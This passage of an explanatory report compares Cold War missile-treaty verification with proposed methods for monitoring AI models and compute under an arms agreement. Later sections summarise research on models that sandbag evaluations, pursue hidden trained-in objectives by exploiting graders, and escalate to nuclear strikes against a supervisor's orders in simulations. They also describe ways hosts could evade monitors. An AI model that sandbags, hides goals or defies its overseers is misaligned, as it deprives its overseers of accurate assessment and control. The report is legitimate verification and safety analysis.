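|---|---|---|
| **Exits** | One gate, with a railway line and a road | One gate with a road, and two other exits |
| **Cameras** | 28 | 4 |
| **Tool for measuring vehicles** | Infrared scanner and computer | Long pole with black and white stripes |
| **Vehicles that inspectors could look inside** | Those at least 14 metres long | Those able to hold cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across |
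| **X-ray machine** | CargoScan | None |

The memorandum ruled out an X-ray machine at Magna unless one side gave notice that it wanted to change the arrangement. In return, Soviet inspectors could look directly at every missile stage above the size limit. The arrangement kept the inside of American rocket motors hidden, while the Soviets had to accept X-rays of a missile that was still in service.

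### Three missiles leave without a scan

CargoScan's X-rays had an energy of nine million electron volts, enough to pass through the railcar, the canister and part of the missile. Lajoie wanted to rule out "a missile inside of a missile", meaning an SS-20 hidden in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. The Los Angeles Times questioned why anyone would hide a weaker weapon inside a stronger one.

The machine did not exist when the treaty was signed, and building it took longer than expected. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who opposed the treaty, complained that it should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988. Soviet officials wanted extensive test results first because they worried that the machine, though permitted to view only a "slice" of the missile, might also reveal details of the motor, perhaps even the composition of its fuel. American officials privately called the requests reasonable.

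American technicians installed the last parts in January 1990 and declared the machine ready in February. The Soviets disagreed, raising concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the procedures for operating the machine jointly and the safety of the X-rays. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector there, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about the effect on the missile's solid fuel and about exposing its design.

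On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, and their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, so both sides agreed to keep the railcar in an inspection building at the gate while their governments talked. It stayed there for eight days under joint watch. The Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor, and the two sides threw a foam football to pass the time. American newspaper columnists later claimed that the guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors, but Lifflander denies this.

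The factory told the Americans that it owed the Soviet Defence Ministry $27,000 in fines because of the delay. On the evening of 9 March, its officials announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its right to scan the missile, and asked them to open the canister, which was the treaty's fallback. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, as they would expect in an SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan, and two more missiles followed the same day after only a manual inspection.

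Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and each government sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns but still let CargoScan make the measurements in the memorandum. The Soviets then accepted the machine, and scanning began before the end of March. According to Lifflander, the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

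The opened canister gave the United States strong evidence about one of the three missiles. For the other two, it had only the outside measurements and knew that the Soviets had been willing to open the first. It could accept this weaker evidence because a few hidden SS-20s would hardly have changed the military balance, and because the experts were arguing over how to operate a machine whose purpose both governments had already accepted.

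### Assurance and exposure

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this kind of conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. The problem is worst when satellites and other remote sensors are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side.

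The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk had secrets to protect, but the two governments found a level of access that both could accept. The Americans needed the length and diameter of a rocket stage, while the Soviets wanted to hide the design of the motor and its fuel. A well-designed machine could measure the stage's dimensions without recording much about the motor or fuel.

Daley calls this property filterability and argues that an AI agreement should have it by design. The monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, rather than relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they see. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The 1989 memorandum contained an early version of this rule. If the Soviets wanted an X-ray machine at Magna, they would first have to show which design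 features stopped it from imaging excluded parts of a missile, and how its data would be stored and reviewed.

The Soviet concern about magnetic tape has an equivalent in AI. Daley warns that a rival can store monitoring data and study it years later with better software. Harmless-looking reports on chip use might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computers are. A state that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it also makes cheating easier to detect.

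Domestic politics can feed the same cycle. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that science cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a measurement, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. Helms similarly cited the late arrival of CargoScan as evidence that nobody could verify the INF Treaty.

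Joint testing before negotiations might help. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States had built a prototype of the Votkinsk portal at a test facility, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Technology* (1989). But the two sides had not tested CargoScan together before signing, and it caused the worst dispute.

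Daley considers an agreement on declared training runs in which the evidence of compliance is an amount of computation. A monitor might be able to measure that amount without exposing the details of the training, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

Military use is harder to monitor because the evidence can itself be secret. The best proof that an army is using a model to choose targets is the request that contains the targets. A monitor that reported only "military" or "civilian" would protect the freight company and the hospital fairly well, but a report of "military" would carry the same risk of attack as a declared list of military tenants.

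### What leaves a data centre

Gate monitoring would work well for chips. Resident inspectors could stop lorries at a data centre or a chip factory and count what was inside, as Soviet inspectors did at Magna. A model's answers would be harder to monitor because they leave through cables.

An inspector who watched a cable would see the network addresses at each end, the time and the amount of data. Encryption would hide the content, but the amount could still be useful. Suppose a data centre sends a million text answers an hour, each of four kilobytes, or four gigabytes in total. A copy of the one-terabyte model discussed earlier would equal 250 hours of this traffic, so a host that sent one out in 13 minutes would be easy to notice. A host could instead spread the copy over several months, and a site that produced video would have much more traffic to hide it in.

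The amount of data reveals very little about how the model is used. A delivery plan for the freight company and a supply plan for the army might both be four kilobytes long. The user's network address would help only if the army connected from its own network, and the army could easily go through a contractor.

If a treaty required the host to decrypt everything at the gate, a rival state would get the medical records, business plans and military secrets of every customer. The proposals below try to avoid this by letting the monitor check a claim about the traffic without reading most of it.

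### Network taps and sealed records

The most detailed design is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft whose author asks readers to find its mistakes. It starts with network taps, small devices that copy the data passing through a data centre's cables. A tap would calculate a fingerprint of each piece of data and give the rival state only the signed fingerprints, while the host would keep the readable records.

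Later, the rival would pick some fingerprints at random, and the host would have to produce the matching records for an audit. The host could not make up false records just for the audit, because it would have committed to the real ones before knowing which the rival would pick.

Suppose a data centre handles a million requests a day and the audit covers 3,000 of them. If 1,000 requests a day broke the rules, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 20 a day did, the chance would fall to about 6% on any given day but would still exceed 80% over 30 days. This supports the draft's argument that a state would find it hard to cheat secretly, because it must escape every audit.

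The taps can prove that a record is the one that passed through a particular cable at a particular time. With enough taps and a check on total chip use, they could also show that the host had not left out much work. They cannot show whether a request was military, which the audit would have to determine from the record.

The taps would also need a guarded building around them. The draft assumes continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling and of everyone who enters the data centre, and sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals. Guards and cameras would, in effect, do the job of the resident inspectors at Votkinsk. According to the draft, the system could use existing components, take weeks or months to install and cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. These are targets, and nobody has yet tested the system as a whole.

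Auditing also differs from the missile gate in timing. Inspectors at Votkinsk examined a railcar before it left, while auditors examine a request after the model has answered it. If the request was for a target list, the attack may already have happened. Daley makes a similar point about training, that finding a forbidden run after somebody has copied the model provides information but no warning.

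### Letting the chip testify

Attestation does the monitoring inside the server. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs the fingerprint with the key. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can check the signature. If the software also calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights, the signed statement can show that the server is running the declared version of the model.

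Commercial AI chips already offer attestation, mainly so that cloud customers can check that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. It works less well when the machine's owner is the suspect. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. They also used a stolen key to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud host has.

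A rival government would also have to trust the manufacturer. The working draft rejects attestation as the main safeguard because neither the United States nor China is likely to believe that the other's chip companies would resist their own government.

Even a perfect attestation would not show whether a model was being used for military purposes. The freight company and the army use the same weights, so the chip would sign the same statement for both. It could distinguish them only if the army ran different software or a fine-tuned model and the treaty listed that version as military.

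### A computer that neither side has to trust alone

The rival would suspect the result of an audit run by the host, but letting the rival run it would expose the host's secrets. The working draft proposes a sealed computing enclosure inside the data centre, with no connection to the outside. The host would feed in the sampled records, and an agreed program would examine them and output only an agreed answer, such as "no violation". The enclosure would then wipe its memory.

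Each state would supply its own computers, which would do the same calculation separately and compare the results. A false answer from one side's machine would cause a mismatch, so neither state would have to trust a chip made by the other. Simple components that both sides could inspect would control what went in and out of these computers. CargoScan needed a similar compromise, with American equipment in a building on Soviet soil and rules about what it could record.

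This is the only proposal here that could directly check how a model is used. The draft describes a permitted model doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to detect, and the system is designed around detecting it. The draft's examples of forbidden work include fraud, covert influence campaigns and help with biological or nuclear weapons. A treaty could add selecting targets.

The agreed program would still have to recognise military work, and it would miss an army's request that was worded like a freight company's. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests, a daily sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms, and the two governments would need a way to investigate them without opening every customer's files. The draft leaves open how they would do this.

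Short answers can also leak secrets, because a rival can ask many slightly different questions and combine the replies. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced this leakage in six limited verification tasks. That is useful evidence for the method, but it is far from a test against an intelligence agency that could also use satellite images, sales records and intercepted messages.

### Proofs that hide the data

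A zero-knowledge proof could perform some of the enclosure's functions mathematically. The host runs a program on secret data and produces a proof that the program gave a certain result. The rival can check the proof without seeing the data, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Combined with the fingerprints from the network taps, such a proof could show that a particular answer came from the declared weights without revealing either.

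Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more work than doing it. In August 2025, Lagrange Labs announced a proof of a complete run of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. The working draft ranks these proofs second to the sealed enclosure, which they would replace if they became practical.

The host could prove a simpler claim with much less computing, namely that none of the day's recorded requests came from an account on an agreed list of military customers. It could do this without naming any other customer. This claim does concern military use, and it is probably the easiest to prove of those discussed here, but it is only useful if the list is complete. If a contractor opened an account for the army and nobody added it to the list, the proof would still be mathematically correct even though the army was using the model.

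## Telling look-alikes apart: the neutron test and tests on models

At Votkinsk, American inspectors used X-rays to tell permitted SS-25s from banned SS-20s as missiles left the factory. They had no X-ray machine at missile bases. The Soviet Union planned to convert some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might conceal an SS-20. The two governments solved this problem with a neutron detector. The neutron test is the treaty's closest parallel to checking whether an AI model is military or civilian, because inspectors had to distinguish a permitted object from a banned one without opening either.

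### Similar canisters, different missiles

The SS-20 and SS-25 were not identical, although accounts of the test often describe them that way. Fujimoto and Benz call them "externally identical", and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes their first stages as identical. The treaty allowed a permitted missile to have no more than one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile. The figures below come from two fact sheets by CSIS, a Washington think tank, *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)* and *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)*.

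| | SS-20 | SS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Status under the treaty** | Banned | Permitted |
| **Range** | 5,000 km | More than 11,000 km |
| **Length** | 16.5 m | 20.5 m |
| **Stages** | 2 | 3 |
| **Warheads** | 3 in one version, 1 in two others | 1 |

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were easy to tell apart when uncovered, but their crews kept them in sealed canisters of about the same size. Because the SS-20 was four metres shorter than the SS-25, measuring an SS-25 canister could not rule out an SS-20 inside. The inspection protocol, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, let inspectors use radiation detectors on the outside of such a canister.

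*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a 1989 presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, points out that the neutron test was the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts. The treaty banned the SS-20 whatever it carried, so the warhead mattered only at the converted bases, where inspectors used it to identify the missile.

### Agreeing on a benchmark

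The plutonium in a nuclear warhead gives off neutrons, and some of them pass through the missile and the canister wall. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of the official American history of the inspections, three warheads produced a different pattern of fast neutrons than a single warhead did. Inspectors therefore needed to know the pattern of a genuine SS-25.

In the summer of 1989, a special American team visited one Soviet base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s to find out. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed that December, records the method. The Soviets presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each. Soviet staff then took the readings while the Americans watched.

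They measured at 57 points beneath each canister, on a half-metre grid, and at up to 24 extra points. They took nine more readings along the top and seven up one side. Each point needed two readings, and a third if the higher exceeded the lower by more than 30%. The average for the two missiles of each type became the benchmark for that point.

The Americans then chose one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, and looked at the missile inside. Otherwise, the Soviets could have put SS-20s in the canisters presented as SS-25s, and a hidden SS-20 would have matched the benchmark in every later inspection. Both sides signed the results and kept a copy, so neither could change the benchmark later.

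The Soviets also needed to be able to trust the detector. The Americans had to bring three, and the Soviets picked one to buy and study for 30 days. The Americans could not know which one the Soviets would pick, so hiding a spying device in any of them would have been risky. The Soviets could also partly dismantle the other two, and the Americans could then test that they still worked.

### The test at a converted base

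An inspection followed these steps:

1. The two sides calibrated the detector with a standard neutron source.
2. The inspectors chose up to ten points beneath the canister from the benchmark grid. They could add up to four along the top.
3. The two sides compared the reading at each point with the SS-25 benchmark.
4. If every reading was within 50% of its benchmark, the missile passed.
5. If any reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister.
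6. After measuring all the canisters, the inspectors chose one that the Soviets had to open even if every canister had passed.

The table shows how the 50% rule worked, using invented readings in counts per second.

| Point | SS-25 benchmark | Accepted range | Canister A | Canister B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 5 to 15 | 12 | 27 |
| **2** | 6 | 3 to 9 | 5 | 8 |
| **3** | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 | 5 |

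Canister A passes. Canister B matches at only one of the three points, so the Soviets would have to open it. The margin could be this wide only because the two missiles gave clearly different readings, which the benchmark visit had to establish before anyone could use the test. An SS-20 with a single warhead would still have had to match the SS-25 at every point the inspectors chose, because the rule did not depend on counting warheads.

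After a failed reading, Soviet staff removed the canister's front cover and opened portholes near the front, and the inspectors looked in. A faulty detector or an unusual missile would therefore have taken some of the Soviets' time and exposed a little of what they kept secret, but it would not by itself have led to an accusation.

According to the official history, the last canister was chosen at random, though the memorandum just let the inspectors choose. They chose after the measurements, when it was too late for the Soviets to swap missiles. Suppose the Soviets had found a way to make an SS-20 pass the neutron test and had hidden one among nine canisters at each base. Opening one canister at random would expose it 11% of the time. Over ten such inspections, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 69%. The neutron test covered every canister, and opening one guarded against a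 flaw in the test.

### Is the warhead nuclear? The Black Sea experiment

The INF Treaty did not require inspectors to tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one of the same type. Negotiators on strategic weapons faced that problem with cruise missiles launched from ships, because the nuclear and conventional versions often looked the same. Similarly, a civilian and a military customer may use the same AI model.

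On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested seven radiation detectors on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences organised the experiment. The Soviets said the ship carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile, and they identified its launch tube. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reported the results from one detector, which measured the energy of gamma rays.

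The detector recorded about 393 gamma rays a second on the tube above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it, and 11 on the open deck. A high count alone is weak evidence, because a ship may carry other radioactive things, such as depleted-uranium bullets. The energies of the gamma rays are much more specific, because each radioactive material emits them at characteristic energies. In 24 minutes of readings, the detector picked up those of both uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of nuclear weapons.

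The detector had to be close to the warhead. Fetter and colleagues estimated that a ten-minute count would identify these materials from up to about four metres above it, but uranium-235 from only 1.5 metres to the side. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues give a range of tens of metres for ordinary warheads without shielding, but the *Slava*'s warhead was inside a thick launch tube. Natural radiation also varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres of the ship, so searching by total count was unreliable. A larger detector or a longer count would not have fixed this.

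A positive result was therefore strong evidence of a nuclear warhead, but a negative result was weaker evidence of its absence, because the crew could have shielded or moved it. Inspectors could look for shielding by checking whether gamma rays from their own source passed through the tube, but even then the result would apply only to that tube on that day. The experiment also used a single warhead in a known position, so it could not show how often inspectors would fail on a ship whose crew was trying to deceive them.

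The readings revealed little about the warhead's design. Warhead models with very different structures fitted the data, including some with twice as much plutonium as others. But the detector picked up uranium-232, which forms in nuclear reactors, and Fetter and colleagues inferred that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. That information wasn't needed to decide whether the missile was nuclear. Fetter and colleagues suggested that future detectors could record only a few narrow energy bands.

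Later designs hid more of the measurements from inspectors. Hamel's *Next-Generation Arms-Control Agreements Based on Emerging Radiation Detection Technologies* describes a British and Norwegian device that examined the materials in an object and showed the inspector only a red or green light. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that American inspectors continued to use the INF neutron equipment under two later treaties, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material.

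### Why the neutron test worked

The neutron test worked under four conditions:

- **A physical difference.** The difference came from the warheads, which a missile needed to do its job. The Soviets could not remove them without making the missile useless as a nuclear weapon.
- **A shared benchmark.** Both sides had watched the same measurements and signed the results.
- **Little disclosure.** The detector counted neutrons and made no picture of the warhead.
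- **A fallback.** When a reading was doubtful, the inspectors could look inside.

The treaty banned missiles by range, which no detector can measure from outside a canister. The difference in neutrons was only an indirect sign of range, but it let inspectors identify the type of missile, and the treaty had already specified which types were legal. A test on an AI model could be useful in the same way if a treaty based legality on something the test could identify.

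### Is this the declared model?

The simplest test compares the fingerprint of the weights on a server with the declared one. It meets two of the conditions better than the neutron test does, because the benchmark is exact and the host reveals practically nothing about the model. The chance that two different files share a fingerprint by accident is negligible.

The fingerprint's weakness is that it has no tolerance. In the neutron test, an SS-25 could differ from its benchmark by 40% and still pass, but a fingerprint mismatch looks the same whether the host has saved the model in a more compact form or replaced it with another.

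Inspectors would then need a way to test whether the two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares two sets of weights to determine whether the models were trained independently or share an ancestor. Among all 210 possible pairs of 21 published models, it identified every related pair. It still worked when one model had been extensively fine-tuned. The test could serve as the equivalent of opening the canister, but it requires access to both sets of weights, so the host would want it done inside a sealed enclosure.

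A matching file on a disk does not prove that the server used it to answer customers. To check that, an auditor can replay a request. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and picks each one partly at random. If the host records the number that started the random sequence, an auditor with the declared weights can rerun the request and should get almost the same answer, though rarely an identical one, because chips round their calculations in slightly different ways.

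*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, presents a test that allows for these differences. One trial imitated a host that secretly runs a compressed version of the declared model to save money. This is hard to detect because the compressed and original versions behave very similarly. With 300 tokens of output, or a little over 200 words, the test scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

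That score does not settle how many false alarms a treaty would produce, which depends on where the parties set the threshold. Fetter and colleagues faced the same choice with gamma rays. A reading three standard deviations above the background occurs by chance 0.13% of the time, and one five standard deviations above it occurs 0.000029% of the time. Suppose inspectors tested each of a data centre's 5,000 servers once a day and the errors followed the same statistics:

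- At three standard deviations, there would be about 6.5 false alarms a day.
- At five, there would be about one every two years.

The stricter threshold requires more output from each server to catch the same violation. This is probably practical, since a busy server produces 300 tokens in seconds.

An auditor without the weights can send a model questions and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested this method in their 2024 paper, *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten answers to each question, it detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Companies often compress or adjust models for ordinary business reasons, so treaty inspectors who treated every mismatch as cheating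 would accuse many innocent hosts.

This method discloses very little, because the inspector writes the questions and never sees a customer's data. But because the questions don't come from customers, a host that recognised them could send them to the declared model and customers' requests to a different one. Replaying real requests, chosen after the model has answered them, is harder to cheat. This is similar to choosing a canister after the measurements were finished.

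These experiments used cooperative or commercial hosts, and a government would try harder to deceive. Baker and colleagues say researchers have yet to solve a related problem, how to confirm from the data passing between chips that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. They expect that states could get around the chip-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

### Has someone fine-tuned it?

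A changed fingerprint can reveal that someone fine-tuned a model, but not for what purpose. The fingerprint would change whether a hospital fine-tuned the model on medical records or an army fine-tuned it on artillery manuals.

Researchers can sometimes identify the subject of the data a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave a model the same random text before and after fine-tuning and compared its internal calculations. The differences often pointed to the subject of the new training data, even though the random text was unrelated to it. An automated investigator given these differences identified the subject much better than one that could only ask the model questions. The method worked on several families of models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

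The original model is a natural benchmark, and the training data would be a good fallback if the host agreed to show it. However, the traces mostly disappeared when the training data was more varied. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from training too heavily on one narrow subject, which a careful developer would avoid. The test might therefore catch a hurried conversion of a civilian model more easily than a well-funded military programme.

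It would not catch the army that shares a model with the freight company, because the army has not fine-tuned anything.

### What can the model do?

A capability evaluation, which scores a model on a fixed set of problems, looks closer to what a treaty would be meant to limit. But before the neutron test could start, readings from the benchmark visit had to differ between the two missiles. The same check on military and civilian models would probably fail, because the leading civilian models already have much of the skill that *WARBENCH* and similar tests measure.

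Scores can also be too low. A model may do badly on a test because its developer trained it to, or because it answers differently when it appears to be under evaluation. Researchers call this sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which scored below their ability, and another team tried to identify which ones.

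The second team could not reliably tell which models were hiding an ability. Questioning failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. A short round of extra training brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. As a treaty fallback, this training would demand more than opening a missile canister, which left the missile unchanged. A government would have to let its rival train a copy of its model.

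### Can inspectors read its purpose from the inside?

If interpretability research could reveal a model's purpose from its internal calculations, it would come close to an X-ray of the canister.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested something like this in 2025. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of scoring well with the system that graded its answers, including by exploiting that system's mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it by using interpretability, questioning the model and searching its training data. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data.

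This is encouraging for laboratories that want to check their own models, but less so for inspectors, because the successful teams had the access that a rival state would be least likely to grant. Four teams and one model are also too few to give an error rate. Finally, the researchers had trained the goal into the model, and an army that plans with an unmodified model leaves no such trace in it.

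The table compares these tests with the neutron test.

| Test | What it can separate | Benchmark | What the host reveals | If the result is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutron test** | An SS-25 from an SS-20 | Readings signed by both sides | Neutron counts | Open the canister |
| **Fingerprint of the weights** | One exact version from all others | The declared string | Almost nothing | Test whether the models are related |
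| **Replayed requests** | The declared model's answers from another's | The declared weights | Sampled requests and answers, unless an enclosure hides them | Replay more requests |
| **Traces of fine-tuning** | An altered model from the original, and sometimes the subject | The original weights | Both sets of weights | Examine the training data |
| **Capability evaluation** | Strong models from weak ones | Agreed problems, but no score that marks a model as military | Answers to the problems | Train a copy to look for hidden ability |
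| **Interpretability** | Some trained-in goals | None that experts everywhere accept | The weights, and often the training data | No agreed method |

### Does AI lack a signal?

Fujimoto and Benz use the neutron test to argue that arms control is not ready for military AI. In their view, no comparable test can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens.

Fujimoto and Benz worry mainly about what a model will do in a crisis. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs of most models ended in violent or nuclear attacks. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. Fujimoto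 and Benz conclude that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will cause a catastrophic escalation, and that an agreement between states that relied on such models would be unenforceable.

They are right about prediction, but the treaty needed the neutron test only to identify a missile. An inspector who had confirmed that a canister held an SS-25 still did not know where the missile was aimed or whether a Soviet commander would ever fire it. A model's identity can be tested too. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that a model and its outputs are what the host declared from verifying that the model has the required properties. They argue that, for many possible rules, most of the work lies in establishing which models, data and code the host used.

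This reply answers only part of the objection. Inspectors only had to identify the missile, because every SS-20 was illegal. Baker and colleagues also caution that a state could perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule and still need to analyze separately whether the rule achieved its purpose. A treaty that banned military use would have that difficulty, since the same model can be legal for one customer and illegal for another.

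Fujimoto and Benz propose measuring computing power instead, but only in military AI. They suspect that more computing power increases the risks of military systems more predictably than those of AI in general, and they call for experiments to test this. This limit would spare civilian companies, but it would require inspectors to know which computing is military before they measured it.

Tests that identify a model could support a narrower rule about which models may run where. Suppose a treaty allowed only three registered models in Hall A of the data centre described earlier and required any model fine-tuned for the armed forces to run in Hall B. Replayed requests could show that a fourth model was answering customers in Hall A, and a comparison of weights could show whether it was derived from one of the registered three. These tests would not detect an officer using a registered model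 in Hall A to plan an attack, because the model would match its declaration.

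## What a cloud host can know about military use

An officer who plans an attack with a registered model leaves no trace in its weights. The cloud host or the model's developer usually runs the server that processes the officer's requests, and both normally see more than a foreign inspector would. If they cannot tell which requests are military, an inspector who depends on their records is unlikely to do better.

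### What the records contain

Suppose an army's logistics staff open an account to use the same general-purpose model as a freight company. The purchase and every later request create records.

| Record | What it could show | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer's identity** | A defence ministry or a known arms company | False details, or a reseller that signs up in its own name |
| **Contract** | A military purpose, or unusual secrecy terms | A general contract for "AI services" |
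| **Billing** | Who pays, and for how much use | Payment through a contractor |
| **Chip use** | How many chips are working, and when | Military and civilian requests load the chips in the same way |
| **Traffic volume** | A sudden rise during an exercise or a war | Other customers' traffic on the same account |
| **Prompts and answers** | The task itself | Privacy terms, encryption that locks out the host, a classified network |

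A cloud host keeps customers' names, contracts and bills to get paid, and it measures chip use and network traffic to run the data center, but only the prompts and the model's answers describe the task.

Encryption protects prompts less from the host than from an inspector who taps the cable outside. The server must decrypt a request before an ordinary model can answer it, so whoever controls the server can usually read it. Some cloud services prevent this with chips that keep the customer's data encrypted in memory. A customer can also rent bare chips and load its own copy of an open model, in which case the host may know only that the chips are busy and the customer has paid.

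Resellers hide the customer more simply, because the host's records name only the reseller. Even a direct customer can mislead a developer, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. Under US export law, whether a company may send someone technical information can depend on that person's nationality and location. Users can falsify their location and disguise who they are, so a developer can't reliably determine their nationality or location.

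### Claude in the Maven targeting system

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems in March 2026.

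Anthropic's complaint began a lawsuit that made unusual detail about this arrangement public. The company had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the government had then designated it a risk to the government's supply chain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favour on 27 August.

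The order sets out what Anthropic can see and do, and neither side disputed these facts. The department gets Anthropic's Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is running. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the limits in its usage policy.

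Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage its own model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". But the government, which had at first based its case on a supposed back door, backed away from that claim in court. It had strong reason to show that Anthropic could see into the system, but it produced no evidence of this.

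The department's best-known use of Claude is in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data company Palantir. American forces struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Maven used Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

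One missile that day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the strike had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the officers had used the model. The objection is fair, because Amodei could know what the policy required, and perhaps what officials had told him, but he had no record of his own to check it against.

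Anthropic sometimes heard about particular operations. A Pentagon official told the court that an Anthropic executive had raised with one of the department's software suppliers the use of Claude in one operation. Since Anthropic could not see the prompts, it must have learned of the operation some other way. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

In this case the contract was public, so an inspector could have learned from a newspaper that the Department of War was using Claude. That would have been enough to detect a violation of a treaty that banned military customers. If the treaty allowed military customers but banned help with choosing targets, inspectors would have needed the prompts and the risk scores, which the military holds and the developer cannot see.

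### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A host that owns the data centre can know more than Anthropic did, but it may have promised not to look. Microsoft sells Azure cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. In May 2025, after press reports that the Israeli military was using these services to target people in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

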